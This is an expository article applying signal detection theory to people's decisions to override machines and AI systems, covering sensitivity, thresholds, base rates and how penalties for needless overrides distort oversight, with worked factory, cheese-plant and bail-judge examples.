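# Signal detection analysis of override decisions and penalties for false alarms

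## Overriding a machine as a detection decision

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people and instruments make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as deciding whether a faint signal is present in noise. Researchers have since applied it to baggage screening, medical imaging and the supervision of automated systems. A person who supervises such a system must repeatedly judge whether the machine is wrong and whether to override it by stopping it, reversing its action or rejecting its output. Researchers can use the theory to calculate two numbers from a record of these decisions, one for how well the person can tell when the machine is wrong and one for how much evidence the person requires before overriding it.

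*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a worker with a stop button beside an assembly robot as an example of a person with real power over a machine. In each cycle the robot fits a part, and occasionally it is about to fit one wrongly. The worker watches the arm, hears the motor, sees how the part sits, and either presses the button or lets the cycle run. Four outcomes are possible; the names in brackets are the standard ones in signal detection theory.

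| | Worker stops the robot | Worker lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot was about to go wrong** | Needed override (hit) | Missed override (miss) |
| **Robot was working correctly** | Needless override (false alarm) | Rightly leaving the machine alone (correct rejection) |

Supervisors make both errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people rely too much on automated outputs and let faulty ones pass, and other research in which people trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate ones. A worker can easily eliminate one error by ignoring the other, either by pressing the button in every cycle so that no fault is missed, or by never pressing it so that no sound cycle is stopped.

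### Evidence, threshold and sensitivity

The theory assumes that everything the worker notices in a cycle adds up to one number, the strength of the evidence that the robot is going wrong. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of a walker on a foggy street who combines the sound of footsteps, a dim outline and a trace of perfume into a single impression that somebody is coming. The number varies from cycle to cycle even when the facts are the same. Over many faulty cycles its values form a bell curve, and over many sound cycles they form another that is centred lower and, in the standard version of the theory, equally wide. The two curves overlap, so a middling value can come from either kind of cycle.

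Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide, and the evidence doesn't help the worker tell faulty cycles from sound ones. The threshold, or criterion, is the value of the evidence above which the worker presses the button. The hit rate, H, is the share of the faulty-cycle curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the sound-cycle curve above it, so raising the threshold lowers both rates.

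Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F come from simple counts, and two formulas lead back from them to the hidden quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The measure c locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c means that the person demands more evidence than a neutral observer would, a negative c that the person demands less. (Landy measures the threshold from the centre of the lower curve, which makes every value larger by d′/2.)

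Suppose the robot runs 1,000 cycles on the day shift and is about to go wrong in 100 of them. The worker stops 70 of the 100 faulty cycles and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Then H = 70/100 = 0.70 and F = 90/900 = 0.10. Their z values are 0.52 and −1.28, so d′ = 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and c = −½(0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38. The table adds two colleagues who supervise the same robot with the same number of faults.

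| Shift | Faulty cycles stopped (of 100) | Sound cycles stopped (of 900) | d′ | c | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70 | 90 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Evening | 40 | 180 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 76% |
| Night | 40 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 92% |

The evening worker and the night worker each miss 60 faults. The evening worker misses them mostly because faulty and sound cycles look much alike to them. The night worker can tell the cycles apart as well as the day worker can, but waits for stronger evidence. Better lighting or more training might help the evening worker, but for the night worker it makes more sense to investigate why they hold back.

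The percentage of correct decisions, in the last column, can be a misleading way to score supervisors. The night worker has the highest percentage but misses most faults, and a worker who never pressed the button would score 90%, ahead of the day shift.

A second measure of the threshold, β, is often easier to picture. It is a likelihood ratio, the likelihood of evidence exactly at the threshold when the machine is wrong divided by its likelihood when the machine is right. If the two curves are equally wide, the natural logarithm of β equals c times d′. The day worker's β is about 2 and the night worker's is about 8, so the night worker overrides only when the evidence is at least about eight times as likely in a faulty cycle as in a sound one.

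If the day worker's sensitivity stays at 1.8 and only the threshold moves, a threshold low enough to stop half of all sound cycles catches 96% of the faults. One that stops 10% of sound cycles catches 70%, one that stops 2% catches 40%, and one that stops 0.1% catches about 10%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) for every possible threshold. The day and night workers are at different points on the same curve. The evening worker is on a lower one, closer to the diagonal where H equals F and decisions are no better than chance. The best point on a curve depends on costs and on the base rate, the share of cases in which the machine is wrong. Changing the threshold only moves a supervisor along the curve, and reaching a higher curve requires better evidence or more skill in judging it.

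All this assumes that the bell curves are equally wide. Landy points out that the data supply two numbers, H and F, and the model has two unknowns, d′ and c, so one pair of rates gives one pair of estimates. Because the model fits any single pair of rates perfectly, a single pair cannot be used to detect that the assumption is false.

### What counts as the signal

Signal detection formulas work for any yes-or-no judgement, so their results mean nothing until someone defines which event is the "signal" and which behaviour is the "response". For override decisions, the signal is a machine error and the response is an override. A false alarm is then always a mistake by the operator, who overrides the machine when it is right.

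Many studies of automation use these terms differently. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, which concerns pill-recognition software, applies the four outcomes to the software, so a false alarm is a flag on a prescription that contains no error. In the vocabulary of overrides, that flag is a false alert, which is a machine error, and the pharmacist's response to it is classified separately. A pharmacist who dismisses the flag has made a needed override, and one who accepts it has missed an override.

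The human's role also differs between the pill software and the assembly robot. The robot acts and the worker may stop it, whereas the software raises an alert that the pharmacist may act on or reject. The same coding covers both, but overriding the robot means intervening, while overriding the software means declining to act.

| | The machine acts, and the person may stop it | The machine raises an alert, and the person may act on it or reject it |
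|---|---|---|
| **The machine is wrong when** | its action is faulty | the alert is false |
| **Needed override** | stopping the faulty action | rejecting the false alert |
| **Missed override** | letting the faulty action run | acting on the false alert |
| **Needless override** | stopping a sound action | rejecting a true alert |
| **Distrust of the machine leads to** | more intervention | less intervention |

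The bottom row causes the most confusion. Distrust lowers the threshold for overriding in both columns. A worker who distrusts the robot presses the button sooner. A nurse who distrusts a monitor overrides it by staying in her chair when it beeps. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, likewise overrode his machine in 1983 by treating its missile warning as false.

Overrides are harder to classify when one machine does the job and another monitors it. Suppose the assembly robot has an alarm that sounds when the arm drifts. The alarm sounds and the arm really is drifting, but a worker who has heard too many false alerts doesn't press the button. By doing nothing, the worker has both needlessly overridden the alarm and missed a needed override of the robot. If an experiment finds that distrust of alerts makes people intervene less, it is evidence of fewer overrides of the robot and more overrides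 of the alarm, so readers first have to settle which machine the result concerns.

When an alarm stays silent, it indicates that nothing is wrong, so a person who acts without an alert is also overriding the machine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person aided by an alarm, with separate sensitivities for the human and the machine, and computes one threshold for when the alarm sounds and another for when it does not. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the person should be more willing to conclude that something is there after an alert, and more willing to conclude that nothing is there after silence. A person who has reason to trust the machine should therefore want more evidence to contradict it, in either direction, than to reach the same conclusion alone.

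### From noisy channels to the oversight of AI

Signal detection theory began in engineering. Landy traces it to 1954 papers on the mathematics of signals in noisy communication channels, which David Green and John Swets drew together in their 1966 textbook. The mathematics applies whether the detector is a person or not. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) list as one of the theory's advantages that the same measures can describe a human, a machine or the two working together.

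*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses how well a human and an automatic monitor perform together in settings such as flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. The automatic monitor watches a process and alerts the human, who then examines the data and confirms or disconfirms the machine's decision. Sorkin and Woods called the human an "alerted monitor" and modelled the pair as two noisy channels observing the same process, with partly correlated noise. Designers usually set the automatic monitor's threshold where its own detection and false-alert rates are best. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best joint performance, which depends heavily on how the human's checking strategy interacts with the machine's threshold. Their analysis implies that an operator's own threshold depends partly on how designers set the alarm.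 They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by tuning the alarm to the operator's workload.

The correlation between the channels matters just as much, as an example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows. An imaginary diagnostic system, DocBot, is right in 90% of cases, and the doctors who check it would be right in 80% on their own. The article asks how often such doctors could tell DocBot's right outputs from its wrong ones. We can answer this if we also assume that there are only two possible diagnoses, that the doctors' errors are independent of DocBot's, and that a doctor overrides DocBot at every disagreement. In 1,000 cases, DocBot errs in 100, and the doctors correct 80 of those. They also wrongly override it in 180 of the 900 cases it got right. Their d′ is a respectable 1.7, but accuracy still falls from 90% to 80% because they override on too little evidence,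 given how rarely DocBot is wrong.

Assuming independence is also generous to the doctors, because the cases DocBot gets wrong may well be hard for them too. If the doctors are right in only 40 of DocBot's 100 errors, and do slightly better elsewhere so that their overall accuracy stays at 80%, they become much worse at catching DocBot's errors, and their d′ for overriding drops to about 0.8.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024, in *Minds and Machines*) is the most direct application of the theory to people who oversee AI. Laws and guidelines demand "effective" oversight, and Langer and colleagues argue that oversight cannot be effective unless people reliably detect errors. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.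 Response bias is another name for the threshold. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one. The argument is conceptual and rests on examples, but it has a practical consequence. If a hospital finds that its radiologists are missing AI errors, it cannot tell from the misses alone whether the radiologists failed to see the errors or saw something odd and did not report it.

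Poor sensitivity and reluctance to speak up call for different remedies. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may find AI malfunctions hard to detect. Requiring them to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight. The article recommends that systems supply better cues, such as indicators of uncertainty. These cues address poor sensitivity, but they would do little for a physician who already sees the problem and has reasons to keep quiet.

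Langer and colleagues extend the scheme from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, whose coding is open to dispute. Everyone accepts the standard by which a diagnosis is wrong, but somebody must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be called unfair, as the article acknowledges. An override of a hiring recommendation can count as needed under one standard and needless under another, so the same behaviour can give one person two different values of d′ and c. Measurement is also at an early stage. According to *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which deals with human judgements of discrimination and not with AI, researchers have often described such judgements in signal detection terms but have only speculated about the roles of sensitivity and response bias, and the study is a first step towards estimating them.

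Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both d′ and the threshold, c, in people working with an AI. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked unaided. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone or with additional material, and one group received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. However, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw recommendations than in the unaided group, a shift that comparing accuracy alone would have missed. The group with tools alone showed no significant change in c.

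Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias that may undermine oversight, which goes further than their data. The signal in their experiment was the presence of a theme, so their c measures how readily people say a theme is present. A person with a lower c is more inclined to override a "no" from the AI and less inclined to override a "yes", so c doesn't show whether the recommendations made people override more or less. The recommendations also moved people towards the neutral point, from a very cautious baseline of 1.16. With ten trials in each phase, the estimates for any one participant are rough. The result does establish, for this task, that an interface can move a threshold without changing sensitivity.

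Overrides can also be rare for reasons outside signal detection theory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection and intervention as a separate process with its own preconditions, including authority, skill and an intervention that is feasible at the time. Sterz and colleagues give the clearest example, a stop button that does not work. Override counts from a worker with such a button would produce a very large c, but it would not measure how much evidence the worker required before trying to intervene.

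Motives blur the boundary between interpreting evidence and being able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how an overseer interprets evidence, but list willingness and reputational cost under the ability to intervene. In signal detection analysis, all of these affect the operator's threshold. An operator who is nearly certain that the machine is wrong, but doesn't intervene for fear of the consequences, has a threshold that the evidence available on the job is unlikely to reach.

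## How costs and base rates set the threshold for overriding

An operator who expects to be penalised for stopping a machine needlessly has reason to wait for stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on the size of the penalty, the cost of a missed fault and how often the machine is wrong. Signal detection theory combines these into the threshold with the highest expected value, meaning the best average result over many similar cases. This threshold is a benchmark for behaviour. Landy reports that people typically move their thresholds in the right direction when costs or base rates change, but not as far as the theory prescribes.

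### From expected value to a threshold

Each of the four possible outcomes has some value to the operator, in money or in anything else the operator cares about. Suppose the operator has seen some evidence, x, and now thinks the machine is wrong with probability P(wrong | x) and right with probability P(right | x). The expected value of overriding is

P(wrong | x) × V(needed override) + P(right | x) × V(needless override)

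and the expected value of doing nothing is

P(wrong | x) × V(missed override) + P(right | x) × V(rightly leaving alone).

Overriding is the better choice when the first sum is larger. Two differences settle the matter. One is V(rightly leaving alone) − V(needless override), which is what the operator loses by interfering with a sound machine. Call it C(needless). The other is V(needed override) − V(missed override), which is what the operator loses by letting a fault through. Call it C(missed). Because both are differences, a bonus for catching a fault raises C(missed) exactly as much as an equal fine for missing one. If both costs are positive, the operator should override when

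P(wrong | x) / P(right | x) > C(needless) / C(missed).

The left-hand side is the odds that the machine is wrong, given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before the operator saw anything, P(wrong)/P(right), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing both sides by the earlier odds leaves the likelihood ratio alone on the left, and the right-hand side becomes the best threshold:

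β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [C(needless) / C(missed)]

Landy derives this rule for any observer who must answer yes or no. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies it to a person who supervises an automated weapon.

The same rule is easier to remember as a probability. The operator should override whenever

P(wrong | x) > C(needless) / [C(needless) + C(missed)].

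If a missed override costs as much as a needless one, the operator should override when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a missed override costs 20 times as much, the operator should override whenever the probability that the machine is wrong is above 1/21, or a little under 5%. The base rate doesn't appear in this version of the threshold because the operator has already used it to work out that probability.

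The position of this threshold on the evidence scale follows from the relation between β, c and d′ for equally wide curves:

c = ln β / d′.

The logarithm of β is the sum of a base-rate term and a cost term, so each shifts the threshold by an amount that doesn't depend on the other. These shifts are often in opposite directions. Landy gives the examples of airport baggage screeners and radiologists who read mammograms. Bombs and tumours are rare, which raises the threshold, but missing one can be disastrous, which lowers it.

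The base rate must be the one that holds at the moment of decision. Douer and Meyer's operator updates it with what the machine has just displayed before applying the formula. For a nurse deciding whether to reject an alert, the relevant base rate is the share of alerts that are false, not the share of all hours in which the monitor malfunctions.

### What a penalty does to the threshold

Take the assembly robot again, now supervised by a worker with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. The robot is about to go wrong in 5% of cycles, or 50 in every 1,000. A missed override costs the factory 100, a needless one costs it 5, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If the worker shares the factory's costs, then

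β = (0.95 / 0.05) × (5 / 100) = 19 × 0.05 = 0.95

and c = ln 0.95 / 2 = −0.03, almost exactly at the midpoint between the curves. The rarity of faults multiplies the required evidence by 19, and the cheapness of a needless stop divides it by 20. With this threshold the worker catches about 85% of the faults and needlessly stops 16.5% of the sound cycles.

The worker should stop the robot when the probability that it needs stopping reaches 5/105, or 4.8%. In 1,000 cycles, this threshold leads to 42 needed overrides and 157 needless ones. Although nearly four out of five overrides are needless, no other threshold would cost the factory less.

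Now suppose the worker also faces a penalty of 45 for each false alarm. The worker still cares about the factory's cost of 5, so a needless stop costs the worker 50, and β rises tenfold to 9.5. The worker now has to believe there is at least a one-in-three chance of a fault before stopping, and catches 45% of the faults.

Suppose also that the worker bears only 10 of the 100 that a miss costs, perhaps because faulty parts are found months later at a customer's plant and nobody traces them to a shift. Then β = 19 × (50/10) = 95. The worker has to be five-sixths sure of a fault before overriding, and catches 10% of the faults. The table gives the factory's loss based on the factory's own costs, not the worker's.

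| Worker's cost of a needless / missed override | β | Faults caught | Sound cycles stopped | Share of overrides that were needed | Factory's loss per 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 100 | 0.95 | 85% | 16.5% | 21% | about 1,550 |
| 50 / 100 | 9.5 | 45% | 1.7% | 59% | about 2,830 |
| 50 / 10 | 95 | 10% | 0.05% | 91% | about 4,500 |
| Worker never overrides | – | 0% | 0% | – | 5,000 |

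The loss in the first row is 7.6 missed overrides at 100 each plus 157 needless ones at 5 each. The worker's sensitivity is the same in the first three rows, which differ only in who bears which losses.

If a manager judged the worker by the share of overrides that turned out to be justified, performance would appear to improve steadily down the table, from 21% to 91%, even as the factory's losses nearly tripled. Telling the worker to be right as often as possible would not help either, because that goal assumes the two errors are equally costly, which makes β 19. The worker would then catch 32% of the faults and cost the factory about 3,440.

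Small departures from the best threshold add little to the factory's loss. A penalty that doubled the worker's cost of a needless stop, from 5 to 10, would raise the loss by 9%, while the tenfold increase in the second row raises it by 83%. The factory could in theory bring β back to 0.95 by also multiplying the worker's cost of a miss by ten, since only the ratio of the two costs enters the formula.

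Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe this kind of loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. They divide a person's shortfall into two parts: the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the parts, they calculate how well the person could have done by following the AI exactly as often but choosing the cases perfectly. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance differently, as accepting an AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't. By that standard, the worker in the first row goes wrong about 164 times in 1,000 cycles, even though they are following the best available policy.

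The same division applies to the robot. The worker in the second row overrides in the cycles with the strongest evidence, so no one with the same evidence could choose the cases better. The whole extra loss of about 1,280 therefore comes from overriding too rarely.

Rare overrides can also be the right response to a reliable robot. Suppose the factory buys a better robot, which goes wrong in 0.5% of cycles, and imposes no penalty. The odds that the robot is right rise from 19 to 199, and β rises to 9.95, almost the same as for the penalised worker. The new threshold catches only 44% of the faults, but any lower threshold would now cost the factory more. A worker who kept the old threshold of 0.95 would cost the factory about 900 per 1,000 cycles, mostly in needless stops, against 500 for a worker who never pressed the button. An observer would need to know the base rate and the costs, as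 well as the threshold, to tell the penalised worker from the one with the better robot.

### Weak evidence magnifies a penalty

In the formula c = ln β / d′, sensitivity (d′) is in the denominator, so the same penalty moves a worker's threshold further when the evidence is poor. A tenfold rise in β moves the threshold by 1.15 standard deviations if d′ is 2, and by 2.3 if d′ is 1. The signal and noise curves also overlap more when d′ is 1.

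| Faults caught at | β = 0.95 | β = 9.5 | β = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 71% | 4% | about 1 in 40,000 |
| d′ = 2 | 85% | 45% | 10% |
| d′ = 3 | 94% | 77% | 49% |

A penalty that would halve the catches of a better-informed worker nearly eliminates those of a worker with d′ = 1, because weak evidence seldom makes anyone one-third sure of a rare event. A worker with d′ = 3 is often close to certain, so a higher threshold rules out fewer of that worker's overrides.

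With a worker whose d′ = 1, the factory loses about 3,010 per 1,000 cycles without the penalty and about 4,810 with it, close to the 5,000 it would lose with nobody at the button. A worker who has a hard task and is penalized for needless overrides therefore adds very little, even if the same penalty would look tolerable in an easier job.

### When never overriding is the best policy

Under the bell-curve model, a worker who follows the formula will still override occasionally at any finite β, because the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the evidence gets stronger. In practice, this may be impossible to distinguish from never overriding. With d′ = 1 and β = 95, the worker catches about one fault in 40,000, which at a 5% base rate means one needed override in roughly 800,000 cycles.

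Most jobs limit how strong the evidence of a fault can be, although the model does not. For example, a gauge stops at the end of its scale, and a camera shows only one side of a part. Suppose the strongest evidence a worker can get is 20 times as likely in a faulty cycle as in a sound one. At a base rate of 5%, this evidence raises the probability of a fault to 20/39, or 51%. That is enough for the worker with the penalty alone, who needs 33%, but not for the worker who also bears only a tenth of the cost of a miss, who needs 83%. For the second worker, the best policy is never to press the button, and watching more closely helps only if it yields stronger evidence.

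The shape of the noise can also limit the likelihood ratio. Landy mentions the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, as a possible alternative for modelling the noise in human judgements. When the centres of two Laplace curves are two standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio levels off at about 17. A worker would then catch 63% of the faults at β = 9.5 and none at β = 95, where the bell curve gave 10%. Predictions about heavily penalised operators therefore depend a good deal on how extreme evidence is assumed to be distributed, which few data sets could test.

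*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case in an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on 30 milk containers alert the control room when a container is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and signals that a full container is empty. If the operator complies, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. An operator who doubts the alert can leave the control room for 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside. If the container was empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

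Going to look is the override here. Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day, so over a working month of 27 days the control room receives 3,888 true alerts for every false one. Hence

β = 3,888 × (750 / 5,040) ≈ 580.

Operators have some evidence of their own, because they connect the pipes when a container is refilled and may remember doing so. They estimated that they could tell a full container from an empty one 90% of the time. An operator is therefore nine times as likely to remember that the container still holds milk when it does as when it doesn't, far short of the required ratio of 580. Even with that memory, the chance that the alert is false is about 0.2%, and complying has an expected cost of under 12 shekels, compared with about 748 for the climb. Douer and colleagues conclude that operators should always comply, even when they suspect the alert is false.

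This conclusion barely depends on the price of milk, which would have to exceed 320,000 shekels a container to justify the climb. It depends far more on the cost of checking. If a camera in the lid reduced that cost to below about 12 shekels, the operator should check whenever the alert contradicts their memory.

The weak point is using 90% for every memory, since some memories are more reliable than others. A container lasts about four hours on average, so someone who filled it 30 minutes ago has much more reason for doubt than someone who vaguely recalls filling it that morning. The climb might well be worthwhile for the first person.

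Douer and colleagues put almost exactly this situation to five people at the factory. In their scenario, an operator on a busy morning complies with a false alert and ruins 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift manager, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, is out of the room. The control-room operator thought that the worker had acted mostly correctly. The other four, including the finance and quality managers, thought the action was wrong and held the worker largely or fully responsible. Several of them said that the worker should have consulted the shift manager. They had a point, since consulting a colleague is an easier check than climbing a ladder. Five answers from one factory don't establish a general tendency. But if managers regularly blame operators for the results of a sound policy, they raise the operators' personal penalty for a missed override, and the operators'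 best threshold falls below the factory's.

A strict "never" also results if an organisation punishes an operator for a needed override as severely as for a miss. The derivation assumed that C(missed) is positive, so that the operator is better off after a needed override than after a missed one. With equal punishment, C(missed) is zero and no evidence is strong enough to make overriding worthwhile for the operator.

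Douer and Meyer's weapons example shows that a supervisor may almost never override a machine, even without a penalty, because the machine is much better at the task. An automated module classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a human with independent information decides whether to engage or abort. Douer and Meyer measure the human's share in the outcome by how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the module's classification is known. A share of zero means the human always does what the module recommends. When human and designer have the same costs, a rational human's share falls below 20% once the module's d′ is more than double the human's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. The human in this model knows exactly how good the module is, which real operators rarely do.

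The human's share rises when the human and the designer weigh the outcomes differently. With a module three times as sensitive as the human, the share is under 10% if their thresholds are similar, but between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. The human relies less on the better detector because the designer has tuned it to a different weighting of outcomes. A personal penalty can therefore make overrides more or less frequent, depending on which outcome triggers it. An operator who must answer for a wrongful strike has a reason to abort sooner, while one who must answer for every abort has a reason to wait.

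### Choosing between a human and an automatic response

If a supervisor with a high threshold prevents few failures, an organisation may ask whether a person should be doing the job at all. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a criterion for that choice, using expected value in much the same way as signal detection theory does. It requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the human and for the automation. It also requires the prior probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect decisions, which are the same whoever does the job. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss per case for either candidate is

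P(failure) × miss rate × C(missed) + P(no failure) × false-alarm rate × C(needless)

and the job should go to the candidate with the lower figure.

Suppose the factory could replace the worker with an automatic cut-out that misses 30% of faults and stops 10% of sound cycles. At its costs, the factory would lose 1,500 from misses and 475 from needless stops, or 1,975 per 1,000 cycles. Errors by the unpenalised worker with d′ = 2 cost about 1,550, so the factory should keep the worker. The worker catches 14.7 percentage points more of the faults than the cut-out does, and stops 6.5 points more of the sound cycles. The worker is the better choice because the ratio of these two differences, 2.3, exceeds the factory's β of 0.95.

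The penalised worker in the second row of the earlier table costs 2,830, so the same comparison now favours the cut-out. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the worker's hit and false-alarm rates under a particular payoff matrix. An engineer who treated those rates as a measure of ability would replace a worker who is better at detecting faults than the cut-out. To compare abilities, the engineer would need to know d′, or at least how the worker performs when needless stops cost the worker no more than they cost the factory.

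Expected value may also be the wrong goal, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria. Optimizing the average over thousands of cycles suits a factory that makes small parts, but the owner of a plant that could not survive a single missed failure might prefer to set a maximum miss rate and accept however many needless stops result.

The factory could also use the worker and the cut-out together. Guo and colleagues treat the performance of the better one alone as the least that a human and an AI should achieve together. Douer and Meyer cite an upper limit for two detectors whose errors are independent, which is that their combined sensitivity is at most the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. The cut-out's error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and the worker's d′ is 2, so the limit is about 2.7. At the factory's costs, a pair that reached this limit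 would lose about 870 per 1,000 cycles, a little over half of what the worker loses alone. A real pair would do less well, because a cut-out that signals only "fault" or "no fault" does not show how strong its evidence is, and because cycles that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other. To get the most from the pair, the factory would also have to reset the cut-out's threshold to take account of the worker, for the reason that Sorkin and Woods gave.

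## Penalties for needless overrides and who bears the cost

The penalty that kept the assembly worker from pressing the stop button was an invented figure, but a workplace can easily create a similar one unintentionally. When a worker stops a sound cycle, the log records who pressed the button and how long the line stood still, whereas a faulty cycle that the worker lets run is logged as a robot fault. Missing the fault costs the factory 20 times as much as the needless stop, but the log links only the needless stop to the worker, so the worker's payoff matrix differs from the factory's.

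McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this imbalance in professions where people receive advice from algorithms. Doctors who face a malpractice claim have to show that they followed accepted practice, so a bad outcome is likely to attract more scrutiny if the doctor went against the algorithm. Errors on the cautious side often go unobserved, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released or how well a rejected job applicant would have worked. When such an error follows an algorithm's recommendation, it is a missed override, and the defendant or applicant bears the harm.

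*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI assessment that a student was potentially suicidal, because of the potential liability. This is a single anecdote, and it shows that he expects a penalty, not that he would receive one. Still, the expectation is enough to raise his threshold for overriding the AI.

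### The cost of a mistake made against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess model this situation with a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The algorithm uses records of many past defendants that the judge has never seen. It recommends jail or release, and the judge then decides. Releasing is a mistake if the defendant goes on to commit a crime or fails to appear in court, and jailing is a mistake if the defendant would have done neither.

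The judge and society both incur a loss of c_I when the judge jails a harmless defendant and c_II when the judge releases a dangerous one. The judge alone incurs an extra loss for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. This extra loss is Δ_II for releasing a dangerous defendant after advice to jail, and Δ_I for jailing a harmless defendant after advice to release. Correct decisions carry no loss. The table gives the judge's losses.

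| Algorithm's advice | Judge's decision | Defendant is harmless | Defendant is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | Jail | c_I (missed override) | 0 |
| Jail | Release | 0 (needed override) | c_II + Δ_II (needless override) |
| Release | Release | 0 | c_II (missed override) |
| Release | Jail | c_I + Δ_I (needless override) | 0 (needed override) |

Both extra losses apply only to needless overrides, so each is a false-alarm penalty. Let p be the probability that the defendant is dangerous, given everything the judge knows, including the algorithm's advice. After advice to jail, the expected loss from releasing is p(c_II + Δ_II), and the expected loss from jailing is (1 − p)c_I. The judge releases the defendant if the first is no larger than the second, which means

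p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

After advice to release, the expected loss from jailing is (1 − p)(c_I + Δ_I), and the expected loss from releasing is p × c_II. The judge jails the defendant if

p > (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).

Without extra losses, both thresholds equal c_I/(c_I + c_II), as the expected-value rule requires. The advice then affects the decision only by changing p, as useful information should. With extra losses, the advice also changes the threshold, which makes the judge's decisions worse for society.

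Suppose society loses 1 when a judge jails a harmless defendant and 3 when a judge releases a dangerous one. A judge with no extra losses releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If Δ_II is 4, the judge releases a defendant against advice only if the risk is 12.5% or less. The judge therefore follows advice to jail a defendant with a 20% risk, at an expected loss to society of 0.8, although the expected loss from release is 0.6. If Δ_I is also 4, the judge follows advice to release until the risk exceeds 62.5%. The judge therefore follows advice to release a defendant with a 50% risk, at an expected loss to society of 1.5, although the expected loss from jail is 0.5.

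How much this matters overall depends on what information the judge and the algorithm each have. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, each gets one number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant is dangerous if their numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. At the costs given above, society's losses per 1,000 defendants are as follows.

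| | Δ_II (after advice to jail) | Δ_I (after advice to release) | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without an algorithm | – | – | 375 |
| Judge with advice | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| Judge with advice | 4 | 0 | 195 |
| Judge with advice | 0 | 4 | 258 |
| Judge with advice | 4 | 4 | 266 |
| Judge who always obeys | unlimited | unlimited | 500 |

Good advice halves the loss, and a moderate penalty cancels only part of that gain. The same penalty of 4 does much more harm after advice to release than after advice to jail, because it multiplies the judge's loss from a needless override by five (from 1 to 5) in the first case and slightly more than doubles it (from 3 to 7) in the second.

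In the last row, the judge's own information is unused, and society would be better off without the algorithm. A designer who knew the judge would always obey could bring the loss back down to 375 by recommending jail more often, whenever the algorithm's number was above one quarter. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings no recommendation policy is as good as letting the judge decide without one. They also find that the extra losses, like the assembly worker's penalty, do more damage when the evidence is poor.

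McLaughlin and Spiess expect Δ_I to be smaller than Δ_II in practice, since the public rarely hears about people who stayed in jail unnecessarily. For the same reason, a judge may care less about c_I, which the model assumes the judge feels in full. If the judge felt only a tenth of c_I, the threshold for release would fall from 25% to about 3% even without a penalty for going against advice. Adding a Δ_II of 4 would lower it further, to 1.4%. In this example, the judge's weaker concern about c_I lowers the threshold more than the penalty does.

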